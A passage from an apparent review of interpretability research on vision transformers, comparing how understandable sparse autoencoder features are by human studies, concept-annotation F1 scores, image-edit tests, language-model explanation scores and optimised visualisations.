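| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what the features were. Much of the work on SAEs and the main test of DUNE use DINOv2. A researcher who finds its features clear could easily be wrong.

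Features active in a small area were easier to understand. Across the six networks, the correlation between this property and the click score was 0.91. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation with ImageNet accuracy, but six networks are too few to rule one out.

This study shows that SAE features from some networks are clearer than those from others, even when researchers extract them in the same way. It tested only SAE features, so it can't show whether people would have done worse with the original neurons.

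### Testing features against human labels

Learned features are usually clearer than neurons, according to both human judgements and automatic scores. These measures are less consistent about which features or SAEs are best, and some scores fail simpler tests. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that the average MonoSemanticity score was nearly the same for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. They note that the score was meant for individual features, not whole SAEs, but many researchers would expect the average to distinguish trained SAEs from the other two.

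Their alternative uses photographs that people have already labelled, including bird photographs with 312 possible attributes, such as a striped belly. For each attribute, they look for the SAE feature that is active on the same photographs:

F₁ = 2 × (photographs with both) / (photographs with the feature + photographs with the attribute)

If an attribute appears in ten photographs and a feature is active in eight, and six photographs are in both sets, F₁ is 12/18, or 0.67. An attribute can also match a group of up to three features, in case the SAE has split it across several features.

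A feature can match a label by coincidence. For instance, a feature for reeds can match the label "striped belly" if birds with striped bellies usually sit on reeds. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one attribute while keeping everything else the same. If a bird's belly changes from solid to striped, a feature for stripes should switch on and one for solid bellies should switch off. The score is the average change in the features for the added attribute minus the average change in those for the removed one, so a perfect score is 1 − (−1) = 2. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero.

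Larger dictionaries did not always help. For TopK SAEs trained on the bird photographs, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On a second dataset of everyday scenes, a better match with the labels did not generally come with a better response to edits. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Pach and colleagues' scores also peaked at a moderate size, about four times the width of the layer.

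This test reflects human concepts more closely than a similarity score does, but it involves no new human judgments. It also doesn't count features that nobody has labelled, even if they are easy to recognise.

### Letting a language model take the test

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gave the task to a language model, Gemma, instead. They divided each photograph into a grid of 16 patches and used another model to caption each patch. Gemma wrote an explanation of an SAE feature from the captions and activations for five photographs, then used it to predict the feature's activation on the patches of ten other photographs. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The score fell to about zero when the researchers shuffled the captions.

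They also gave 21 people a similar task with the photographs themselves, using one feature for branches and one for water. Gemma scored 0.66 and 0.88 on the two features, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Across photographs, Gemma's scores and people's had a correlation of 0.62. This suggests that people and the model tend to score lower on the same photographs, but the correlation comes from only 14 photographs and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Chiaburu and colleagues had also removed five people whose explanations were vague or missing, which may have made the agreement look stronger.

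The explanation score and the MonoSemanticity score often gave conflicting results. On the last layer of DINOv2, for example, the original neurons had a slightly higher MonoSemanticity score than the SAE features (0.060 against 0.050) but a lower explanation score (0.28 against 0.35). Across 27 SAEs, the two scores were not clearly correlated.

These disagreements may arise because Chiaburu and colleagues divided the MonoSemanticity sum by the number of pairs, which penalises any feature that is inactive on most images, as in the last column of the matchstick table. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how the corrected score compares with explanations. Their TopK SAEs also kept about 2,460 features active per patch, compared with 38 in the 2026 study of six transformers, so more typical SAEs may not have such low explanation scores.

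### Optimised pictures before and after separation

The strongest evidence from people that separation helps is the 2024 comparison of neurons and directions. It used only photographs, so it did not test whether separation also makes optimised pictures more useful.

Separation seems likely to help people somewhat, because a viewer can tell a neuron's facets apart when nine photographs show them side by side, but not when an optimised picture blends them. However, separation does not make optimised pictures look more natural. Even if a part were perfectly separated, people might still learn more about it from photographs than from an optimised picture. The main benefit of separation would then be to help researchers choose the right photographs.

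Of these studies, only SPADE's test with 24 volunteers compares optimised pictures of the same neuron before and after decomposition. Hesse and colleagues show both kinds of picture for their clock-and-cauliflower channel, but do not test whether people understand the pictures made after decomposition better. In the 2026 study of six transformers, people always saw the optimised picture together with photographs and heatmaps, so we don't know how much it helped by itself.

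SPADE's volunteers never saw top-activating photographs in place of the optimised pictures. A fuller experiment would show each group either optimised pictures or photographs, for either the whole neuron or one separated part, and ask everyone to predict what happens when part of an image is covered. If blending is the main problem with optimised pictures, separating the concepts should bring the accuracy of predictions made from them much closer to that of predictions made from photographs.
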